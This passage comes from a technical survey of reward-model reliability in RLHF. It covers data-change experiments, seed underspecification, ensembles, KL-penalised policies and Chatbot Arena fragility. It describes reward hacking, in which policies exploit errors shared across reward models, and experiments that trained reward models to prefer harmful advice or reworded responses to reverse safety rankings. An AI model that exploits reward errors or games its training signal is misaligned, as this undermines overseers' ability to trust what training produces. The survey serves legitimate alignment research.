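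Puri and Prakash's control comes closer to a harmless change in the data. They trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as preferred. The Llama version then scored harmful advice above sound advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none. The rate was 19.4% when they updated all the model's parameters instead of a small added set. The polite answers were also longer, more hedged and less specific, which may explain part of the increase. The change in the score gap was more striking. The original model scored sound advice an average of 37 points above harmful advice, but the gap was only 3 points after the politeness training. In Bradley-Terry terms, the predicted chance that the harmful answer is better rose from practically zero to about 5% for an average pair, although most rankings stayed the same.

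Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same harmful pairs. They took a language model's preferred answer to be the one to which it assigned the higher probability per token. The Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs before training, in 54–56% after SFT and in 67–71% after DPO. The Qwen model went from 23% to 46–47% after SFT and to only 30–31% after DPO. The researchers also asked the language models the eight open-ended questions, and judged between 1.2% and 8% of replies to be misaligned after SFT and none of 800 after DPO.

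Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The direction of the difference is clear, but its size is uncertain because the two measures are not equivalent. DPO's implicit reward is relative to the starting model, but they used the language model's raw probabilities, which still reflect how much more likely the sound answers were before training. A DPO model could have learned an implicit reward that favours harm in most pairs and still give the sound answers more probability. They also did not train a policy on the altered reward models, so they did not establish how much of the preference for harm a policy would learn.

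### Corrupted labels and average accuracy

Other experiments suggest that models' predictions are stable under such changes. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 40% of the pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with DPO and with their own method, GAPO. GAPO gives less weight to pairs whose score gap shrinks most when the model's parameters move slightly in an unfavourable direction. The table shows the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

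| Labels flipped | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, DPO | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| At random, GAPO | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| By length, DPO | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| By length, GAPO | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

With random flips, DPO's accuracy barely changed until more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. If small changes in the data usually overturned a model's preferences broadly, accuracy should have dropped much sooner. It didn't because random flips weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If a share $f$ of labels is flipped, a true preference $p$ appears in the data as $f + (1-2f)p$, which is closer to 0.5 than $p$ but on the same side.

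Flipping labels in a pattern lowered accuracy far more than flipping them at random. In the lower half of the table, Cho and colleagues chose which pairs to flip by length, so that the labels favored shorter responses. Flipping 10% of the labels this way cut DPO's accuracy to 51.7%, close to guessing. Random errors largely cancel out because they push the model's judgments of shared features in different directions, while these errors all push it toward preferring shorter responses. The slight recovery at 20% suggests that the individual figures are noisy, but the gap of more than ten points at a flip rate of 10% is much larger than the table's other irregularities.

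Even random flips can harm the policy more than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO, a variant of DPO, and measured how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, after correcting for length. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered this win rate from 32.1% to 25.1%. Three other runs on clean data with different random seeds scored between 30.4% and 33.0%.

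Average accuracy can also stay steady while predictions for particular unseen preferences change greatly. In Xu and Kankanhalli's numerical example, the implied probability of preferring $i$ over $j$ is 0.67. Flipping 10% of all labels at random changes the two known probabilities from 0.99 and 0.02 to 0.892 and 0.116, and the implied probability falls to 0.52. Flipping 3% of the comparisons of $i$ with $k$, and no others, lowers it from 0.67 to 0.33, which reverses the order. In both cases accuracy on the compared pairs stays the same, as it did for Models A and B.

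Accuracy is also a poor measure of how often two models agree. DPO ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly when trained on clean labels and 62.3% when 10% of the labels were flipped at random. The two models could disagree on as few as 1% of the pairs or as many as 74%, because pairs that only one model ranks correctly can offset pairs that only the other does. Finding the actual figure requires counting the pairs they rank differently.

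Puri and Prakash tested the harmful reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models that covers factual accuracy, mathematics, instruction following and safety. The Llama version's overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after financial training and to 78.5% after medical training, still above the unaltered Qwen version's 77.9%. Its score on the safety questions fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points, respectively. A developer who saw only these scores would conclude that the model had become slightly worse, but it now preferred the harmful answer in about nine out of ten requests for everyday advice.

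## Experiments that retrain reward models on the same data

A developer can train a reward model twice on the same comparisons and get two different models. The random seed sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the comparisons, and the data may be too sparse to cancel out the seed's effects. A training procedure is underspecified if it produces models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source but differ on data from elsewhere. Eisenstein and colleagues took this term from earlier work on machine learning and ran the founding experiment on underspecification in reward models.

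### Twenty-five models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of web text they were trained on. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times on the same data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The first two tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts and replies from an assistant, and the models were fine-tuned for these on preference comparisons. The third was to judge whether a news summary is factually consistent with its source, and the models were fine-tuned for this on pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other.

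The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 69.2% on assistant replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points across all tasks and sizes.

The researchers then had the models pick the best of 16 new responses to each prompt. The table shows how often two models picked the same one. Two models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time.

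| Model size | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 45% | 70% | 41% | 62% |
| 770 million | 39% | 65% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |

Models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time in every case. Changing only the fine-tuning seed still changed the choice in 30% to 45% of cases, and did so more often in larger models.

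These figures make the disagreement look more serious than it is, because the best few of 16 responses are often close in quality. For the largest summary models in the same experiment, best-of-16 selection raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.45, as measured by the model that made the selection. Models from other pretraining runs gave the selected summaries an average of 2.02, which is about three quarters of the improvement. Models that shared the selector's pretraining showed 89% of it. With only two summaries to choose from, models from different pretraining runs picked the same one 78% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, both results for models from different pretraining runs imply a correlation of about 0.77 between two such models. Retrained models therefore scored summaries similarly overall, but often differed on which one was best.

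Agreement between reward models fell further as a policy trained against one of them. During RLHF on the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation declined during training, most when the KL penalty was weak and the two models came from different pretraining runs.

This decline is better evidence of underspecification than the matching accuracies, because equally accurate models may already disagree on many held-out pairs. The experiment shows that retraining changes predictions of unseen preferences, but it doesn't test Xu and Kankanhalli's theorem because it doesn't separate strong training preferences from moderate ones. The changes could come from the features each network happened to rely on.

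### Later seed studies

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan used ten reward models that differed only in their scoring layers, though they describe the models as independently trained. They trained one Gemma-2B reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, attached nine more scoring layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten layers. On four categories of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the variance of the ten scores for the same response ranged from about 3 to 14.

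Part of this spread could be a difference of scale. The researchers' check of score differences showed that the spread isn't only a constant offset, but if one layer's scores were twice another's, the score differences would vary in the same way, even though the two layers would rank every pair identically. Some of the spread may also be left over from the starting weights, since 2,060 training steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 let the optimiser move each weight by roughly 0.02 at most. Using the ten layers to estimate uncertainty is useful and takes little compute, but they are weaker evidence of how far retrained models diverge than the 25 T5 models.

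In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a more modern reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, with five different random seeds. The average score on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation was between 1.9 and 3.6 points in five of the six categories and 7.2 points in "Ties", which tests how models score answers of similar quality. When the researchers repeated the training five times with one fixed seed, the standard deviation for Ties fell to 0.8 points, so rounding errors and other hardware effects explain little of the variation.

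The overall score is stable partly because it averages six categories. If the categories varied independently, the standard deviation of their mean would be about 1.6 points, even with the swings in Ties. The runs with the fixed seed had an overall score within a point of the average over the five different seeds, but they scored 9 points higher on safety and 5 points lower in the Focus category. If nothing else differed between the two sets of runs, a developer's choice of seed could raise or lower the safety score by 9 points with almost no change in the overall score.

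### What pretraining supplies

The pretraining run matters so much, even when the preference data are the same, because the comparisons have little effect on some of a reward model's judgements. Those judgements depend instead on what the model learned in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied this with one-word answers, which are unlike most responses in preference datasets. They scored every word and word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

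One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The first gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the second to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The effect was medium-sized. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any reward training. It also appeared when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

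Swapping Gemma for Llama is a much bigger change than using a new seed, so these results don't measure how unstable retraining is. They do help explain the gap between the columns of the T5 table. Models that share their pretraining rely on the same learned tendencies in cases the comparisons don't settle, so they agree with one another more than the data justify.

### From scores to a policy

Disagreement between reward models matters in proportion to what training does with it. Rearranging the equation behind DPO gives the best possible policy for the KL-penalised objective of RLHF:

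$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective. For a given prompt, the objective then equals

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

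Dividing the formula for response $i$ by the formula for response $j$ cancels $Z(x)$ and shows that the scores multiply the odds of producing $i$ instead of $j$ by $e^{(r_i-r_j)/\beta}$. The score gap between $i$ and $j$ is 5.3 for model A and 0.005 for model B, although the two models nearly agree on the training pairs. The table shows the factor by which each model changes the odds, calculated from unrounded gaps.

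| $\beta$ | Gap of 5.3 (Model A) | Gap of 0.005 (Model B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | about 42,000 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | about $10^{23}$ | 1.05 |

Halving $\beta$ squares the factor. Suppose the starting policy produces $j$ a thousand times as often as $i$. With Model A's scores, the share of $i$ among these two responses rises from 0.1% to 17% when $\beta = 1$ and to 98% when $\beta = 0.5$. With Model B's scores, it stays at about 0.1% for both values of $\beta$.

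Disagreements smaller than 5.3 can also matter. If two reward models disagree by $d$ about the score gap between two responses, their optimal policies differ by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$ in the odds of producing one response over the other. Eisenstein and colleagues used penalties $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5. At 0.1, a disagreement of half a point produces a factor of 148, and at 0.01 a twentieth of a point produces the same factor. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so these factors indicate the direction in which the two policies diverge rather than how much they will finally differ.

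### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model with low error on the training data can still lead to a bad policy, because the error is an average over the responses in the data and the policy can move to other responses. Suppose a starting policy's responses to a prompt all deserve and receive a score of 0, except for one bad response that makes up 0.1% of the output, deserves −5 and receives +5. The average error is only 0.01. The bad response appears in about 0.2% of random pairs, so ranking it wrongly lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.5$, however, the best policy for these scores multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and produces it 96% of the time. Average true reward falls from almost 0 to −4.8.

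A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best achievable value of the objective, calculated with the true reward. Either of two conditions keeps regret low. First, if the reward model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible response, the learned and true rewards of any policy differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. Second, if the average error is $\varepsilon$ and neither the trained policy nor the best one produces any response more than $C$ times as often as the training data contain it, the regret is at most $2C\varepsilon$. In the example, $C$ is about 960, so the second bound is too loose to help. A stronger KL penalty lowers $C$, but it also limits how far the policy can shift toward better responses than those it started with.

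*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the second condition failing over time in a toy problem where each "response" is a point on a square. The reward model was accurate for the points that the starting policy produced. As the policy moved, accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then began to drop. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples that the current policy is likely to produce, a method called importance weighting, restored its accuracy near the current policy. After three rounds the policy was close to optimal, while ordinary training stalled.

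### Accuracy and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if the model barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to produce. They measure separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores of responses drawn from the policy. With rewards between −1 and 1, as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward (true or learned) by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

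So for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while one with almost no accuracy can raise it quickly. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and ranks the others wrongly. The proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable probability and that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, neither of which is true of a real language model.

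Models A and B have the same accuracy because they rank all three options identically. But for a policy that produces $i$ and $j$ equally often, the reward variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their scores, which makes it about a million times as large under Model A. Putting both models' scores on a common scale would shrink this ratio, but it would still be very large.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the ground truth's score differences without changing its rankings. The table shows four of the six and the ground truth, all on the same scale.

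| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed ground truth raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models did better than the ground truth. Over the first epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

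The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general because it comes from only six models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect. The advantage of high variance was also temporary. In longer runs with the trained models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. A perfectly accurate model is always optimal for best-of-$n$ selection, which involves no gradual learning.

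These results give another reason why two retrained models with equal accuracy can lead to different policies. They also mean that a reward model's quality depends on the policy it trains. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for one starting policy and worse for a different one, and in their experiments the best reward model varied with the language model being trained.

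### What ensembles gain

If retraining yields different models, one remedy is to train several and combine their scores. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), such ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Alternatives include statistically approximating the uncertainty in a single model's weights and training a model to predict a variance along with each score.

Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models at a time, using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. These rules performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

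For the largest models, summaries that a single reward model chose from 64 candidates beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% for one whose members came from different pretraining runs. For assistant replies chosen from 32 candidates, the corresponding win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Ensembles also beat single models when PaLM 2 was used as a separate judge, although its ratings did not differ significantly between the two types of ensemble on assistant replies.

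Gains were larger in RLHF when the KL penalty was weak. The table shows the larger model's average score for summaries, with single reward models and with ensembles that average the scores of reward models from different pretraining runs.

| $\beta$ | Single, 220 million | Ensemble, 220 million | Single, 770 million | Ensemble, 770 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.38 |
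| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.51 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.43 | 2.04 |

At $\beta = 0.3$ the policy stays close to its starting point, and the ensemble makes no difference. At 0.01, single models of both sizes give worse results than at 0.03, which suggests that the policy has begun to exploit their errors. The larger ensemble avoids this decline, while the smaller one reduces it but still loses much of what it had gained. An ensemble of five also takes far more compute than one model, particularly if a developer has to pretrain every member.

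### Penalising disagreement

Averaging an ensemble's scores ignores how much its members disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two rules that account for disagreement, either by using the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. It proposes that reward models should output a probability distribution over scores, which determines a single adjusted reward for the KL-penalised objective.

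Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the penalty. Their objective for each response is

$$r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ensemble's scores. Moving towards a response about which the ensemble disagrees therefore costs more. They prove, for a simplified version of the problem, that this never increases the risk of ending up with a worse policy than the starting one. The proof assumes that errors are independent across responses and average out to zero, which excludes any bias that the members share.

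The paper also gives a formula for the best policy, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$. This is correct only if the variance is the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise, adding a constant to all the scores would change the policy given by the formula, although it doesn't change which policy maximises the objective. With negative scores, the formula would even favour the responses the ensemble is least certain about. The experiments optimised the objective directly, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

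In the one experiment that used the ensemble of ten layers, the researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method and scored them with a larger reward model. The average reward was 0.31 with ordinary training and 0.34 with the variance-aware method, a difference that chance could explain. But the variance-aware method reduced the variance between policies from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that did worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%. In six further experiments with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, that share fell by between 5 and 29 percentage points. In those experiments, a language model supplied a range of plausible scores for each response, and the researchers drew the reward at random from that range instead of using retrained reward models as the source of uncertainty.

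The method reduced risk without a measurable loss of average reward, but the reason is less clear. In the paper's printed objectives, ordinary training weights the penalty by 1, and the variance-aware method weights it by the variance. The ensemble's variances on RewardBench were 3 or more, so the variance-aware method probably held its policies closer to the starting model throughout. When the researchers narrowed the range of possible scores from 1–100 to 1–10, the method's advantage in variance shrank from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to the variances becoming more alike across responses, but narrowing the range also makes all the variances smaller, which weakens the penalty. The researchers would have to compare the method with a uniform penalty of the same average strength to show that knowing where the ensemble disagrees helps.

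### Errors that every member shares

Combining scores cannot correct a mistake that every member of an ensemble makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes in their policies after RLHF, even when the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data, among both preferred and rejected replies, but roughly 50% of the replies from the policy trained with the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague statement is harder to get wrong. Policies trained with a single reward model drifted in the same directions.

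Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much such shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of $J$ members has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two members have an average correlation of $\rho$, then the error of the mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the members of an ensemble have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five of them reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 50%.

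For best-of-$K$ selection, the expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the $K$ candidates, is provably at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's error, provided that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. For 16 candidates and a single model whose error has standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, this bound is 4.7. An ensemble of five such models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 3.6, and an infinitely large ensemble lowers it to 3.3. The guarantee extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors continue to meet the same condition as the search proceeds. A policy that learns that lists score well and then produces more of them violates this condition.

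Disagreement among the members also cannot reveal errors they all share. If every member gives lists two extra points, the scores are the same as if lists really were two points better, so nothing computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases. The correlation of 0.77 between T5 models from different pretraining runs is ambiguous in the same way, since it reflects both what the models learned correctly and the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab also cite an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and choosing new comparisons by that uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

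Detecting an error shared by a whole ensemble requires an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this measure looks exactly like a shared error. A measure trained on the same preferences as the ensemble may also share its mistakes and fail to reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on their preference data, revealed more reward hacking than evaluation with their larger T5 model. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because the noise cancels when the ensemble's errors are compared against both.

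## Reward models and leaderboards in actual use

The theorem on strong preferences matters in practice only if reward models often make strong predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli checked whether they do, using two public reward models, Nvidia's Nemotron-70B-Reward and an older, much smaller DeBERTa model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They ran both on the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations. In each pair, an annotator had chosen one response and rejected the other.

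| Probability given to the chosen response | Nemotron | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 13.8% of pairs | 0.3% of pairs |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 42.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 18.4% | 14.8% |
| 0.99 or more | 21.0% | 2.0% |

The two models differ because Nemotron's scores are more spread out. A probability of 0.9 requires a score gap of 2.2, and 0.99 requires 4.6. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the counts imply that their standard deviation is about 3.7 for Nemotron and 1.3 for DeBERTa. If we allow for the chosen response's higher average score, the scores themselves would have standard deviations of about 2.8 and 1.1. These are close to the values of 3 and 1 used earlier. With those values, the unseen preference changes more than ten times as fast as a known one in roughly 18% and 0.3% of random triples, respectively.

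Strong predictions are therefore common in one of these models and rare in the other, but this difference partly reflects the scale each model uses for its scores. Dividing all of Nemotron's scores by three would leave its rankings and accuracy unchanged, yet by the same approximation fewer than one pair in a thousand would still have a predicted probability of at least 0.99. If a developer also divided the KL penalty $\beta$ by three, training would produce exactly the same policy.

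### Confidence and agreement among annotators

A prediction of 0.99 should mean that about 99 in 100 annotators would choose the favored response. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, which is enough for a rough check. When DeBERTa gave one response a probability of at least 0.9, the annotator chose the other response 5.5% of the time, which is consistent with the predictions. For Nemotron, the figure was 31%. DeBERTa had the advantage of training on comparisons from the same dataset, so the gap may only mean that Nemotron learned a different standard of quality.

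*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the link between confidence and agreement, using two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or in how people read the prompt. In the examples the researchers checked by hand, the amount of detail contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%.

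They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability these models gave to the response they scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
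| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Annotators disagreed strongly | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Training on every label made the predictions more moderate, but by about the same amount whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair. A likely reason is that the models score features common to many responses. If most people prefer more detail on most prompts, a model will favour the more detailed answer even on a prompt where opinion is split.

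Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a small score gap could identify the pairs that strongly divided annotators. They measured this by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.494 and Nemotron only 0.400, so Nemotron's gaps tended to be larger when annotators were divided. The AUROC depends only on the order of the gaps, so Nemotron's result cannot be explained by the scale of its gaps, which may not be log-odds because Nvidia trained the model partly by regression on numerical ratings.

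The responses do contain some information about disagreement, since a model trained to predict a variance along with each score reached 0.615. Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

A reward model's strong predictions are thus poor evidence that preferences are nearly unanimous. A learned value of 0.99 for the theorem's $p_{ik}$ may reflect the scale of the scores and the features the model relies on, even if a quarter of annotators would choose $k$.

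### Two similar refusals

Xu and Kankanhalli built an example to show that sensitivity can affect a real reward model. It comes from an HH-RLHF conversation in which a user asks how to harm someone. The annotator chose a response that gives no help and asks why the user wants to know, and rejected a long one that offers harmful suggestions.

They wrote two more responses. The second refusal repeats the first and adds a sentence expressing reluctance to answer. The second harmful response shortens the long one and includes only vague suggestions. Nemotron gave the following probabilities.

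| | Beats the long harmful response | Beats the short harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Original refusal | 0.9993 | 0.95 |
| Refusal with an added sentence | 0.9820 | 0.44 |

The two refusals look almost equally good when compared with the long response. The first easily beats the short harmful response, but the second narrowly loses to it, so best-of-$n$ selection between the second refusal and the short response would return the harmful response.

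The second column can be calculated by multiplying odds, using the first column and the long response's 0.0141 probability of beating the short one. The theorem holds for any model that gives each response a single score, so this example does not test it. The example does show that one added sentence lowered a refusal's score by about 3.3 points, more than the estimated standard deviation of Nemotron's scores. This large drop is hard to see in the comparison with the long response.

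Xu and Kankanhalli built this example by starting from a pair with a probability of at least 0.99 and editing the responses until the other probabilities were near the values they wanted. One such case shows that the problem is possible, but not how often it occurs. It also tests only rewording, so it doesn't show whether retraining, or adding near-duplicate responses to the training data, would move a refusal's score as much.

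### How often rewording changes a ranking

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a much larger search for rewordings that reverse a reward model's correct rankings. The researchers started with 2,312 pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness test set and kept those that the model ranked correctly. For each pair, they calculated which words in the two responses most influenced the score difference. GPT-4o then rewrote the text at the five most influential positions in each response, with instructions to preserve the meaning. They repeated this until the ranking reversed, up to 15 times.

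| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly at first | Of these, reversed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% |

The models thus ranked only 25% to 40% of all the pairs correctly both before and after the search. Beaver-7B, whose developers trained it specifically for safety, did worst.

Some reversals may be reasonable, because rewriting can change the tone. In one published example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The original version of the better reply begins by gently observing that the user seems to drink to cope with stress. The rewrite opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". A person might well like the rewrite less, although the advice is the same.

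The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to separate the Llama model's internal activations into more distinct features, then trained a detector on those features. The detector distinguished reworded pairs from originals with 95% accuracy. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 73%, so the detector had probably learned GPT-4o's style as well as signs of instability.

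Ordinary rewording does much less damage. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used a small language model to restyle a random 1% of HH-RLHF, about 1,600 pairs, without regard to which words mattered most. An OpenAssistant DeBERTa reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of the full dataset and 71% of the restyled pairs. Of the five features they examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. If the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the model would newly disagree with the annotator rose by 13%. The two studies used different models and data, and the three-point fall could hide larger changes in both directions. Still, the contrast suggests that reward models have many weaknesses that undirected rewording seldom exposes. Training a policy against a reward model is a kind of search, so the targeted results may better indicate what a policy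 could exploit.

### Pairs that training leaves wrong

Revel and colleagues mainly wanted to see how training on HH-RLHF had changed a reward model. They compared two OpenAssistant models, one trained on three other datasets and one on those three plus HH-RLHF. The first agreed with annotators on 57% of the 160,800 pairs and the second on 74%. They call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance" because the second model still scored the rejected response higher on data it had been trained on.

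Training taught the intended values. Holding other features constant, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one under the first model and 2.09 points higher under the second. However, 8% of the pairs went from right to wrong. About 15% would have done so if the two models' errors had been unrelated, so these reversals need not mean that training damaged the model. Many pairs had nearly equal scores, so a small shift was enough to reverse them.

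Much of the resistance may come from the labels. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which response was more helpful or harmless, and it rated 73% of pairs as no different. In the remaining pairs, its choice matched the annotator's 86% of the time when both reward models had also agreed with the annotator, but only 34% of the time when both had disagreed. A reward model that disagrees with a label is therefore not always wrong, though the disagreement could also reflect a bias that reward models share with GPT-4 Turbo.

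### Two votes out of 57,477

Public leaderboards also rely on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove from Chatbot Arena to change its leader. Trying every combination is impractical because 57,477 votes form 1.65 billion pairs, and the number of larger sets is far greater.

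Their method starts by fitting the scores to all the votes. It then takes two models, one inside the top $k$ and one outside it, and estimates how removing each vote would change the gap between their scores. For vote $n$ the estimate is

$$-\,(e_i-e_j)^\top (X^\top V X)^{-1} x_n\,(y_n-\hat p_n)$$

$y_n$ is 1 if the first model in the match won and 0 if it lost, and $\hat p_n$ is its predicted chance of winning. The vector $x_n$ records which models played, and $e_i - e_j$ selects the difference between the scores of models $i$ and $j$. The matrix $X$ stacks the vectors $x_n$ for all the votes, and $V$ contains the values of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Together, $X$ and $V$ measure how precisely the votes determine the scores. The paper prints a factor of $\hat p_n(1-\hat p_n)$ that is not in the standard formula.

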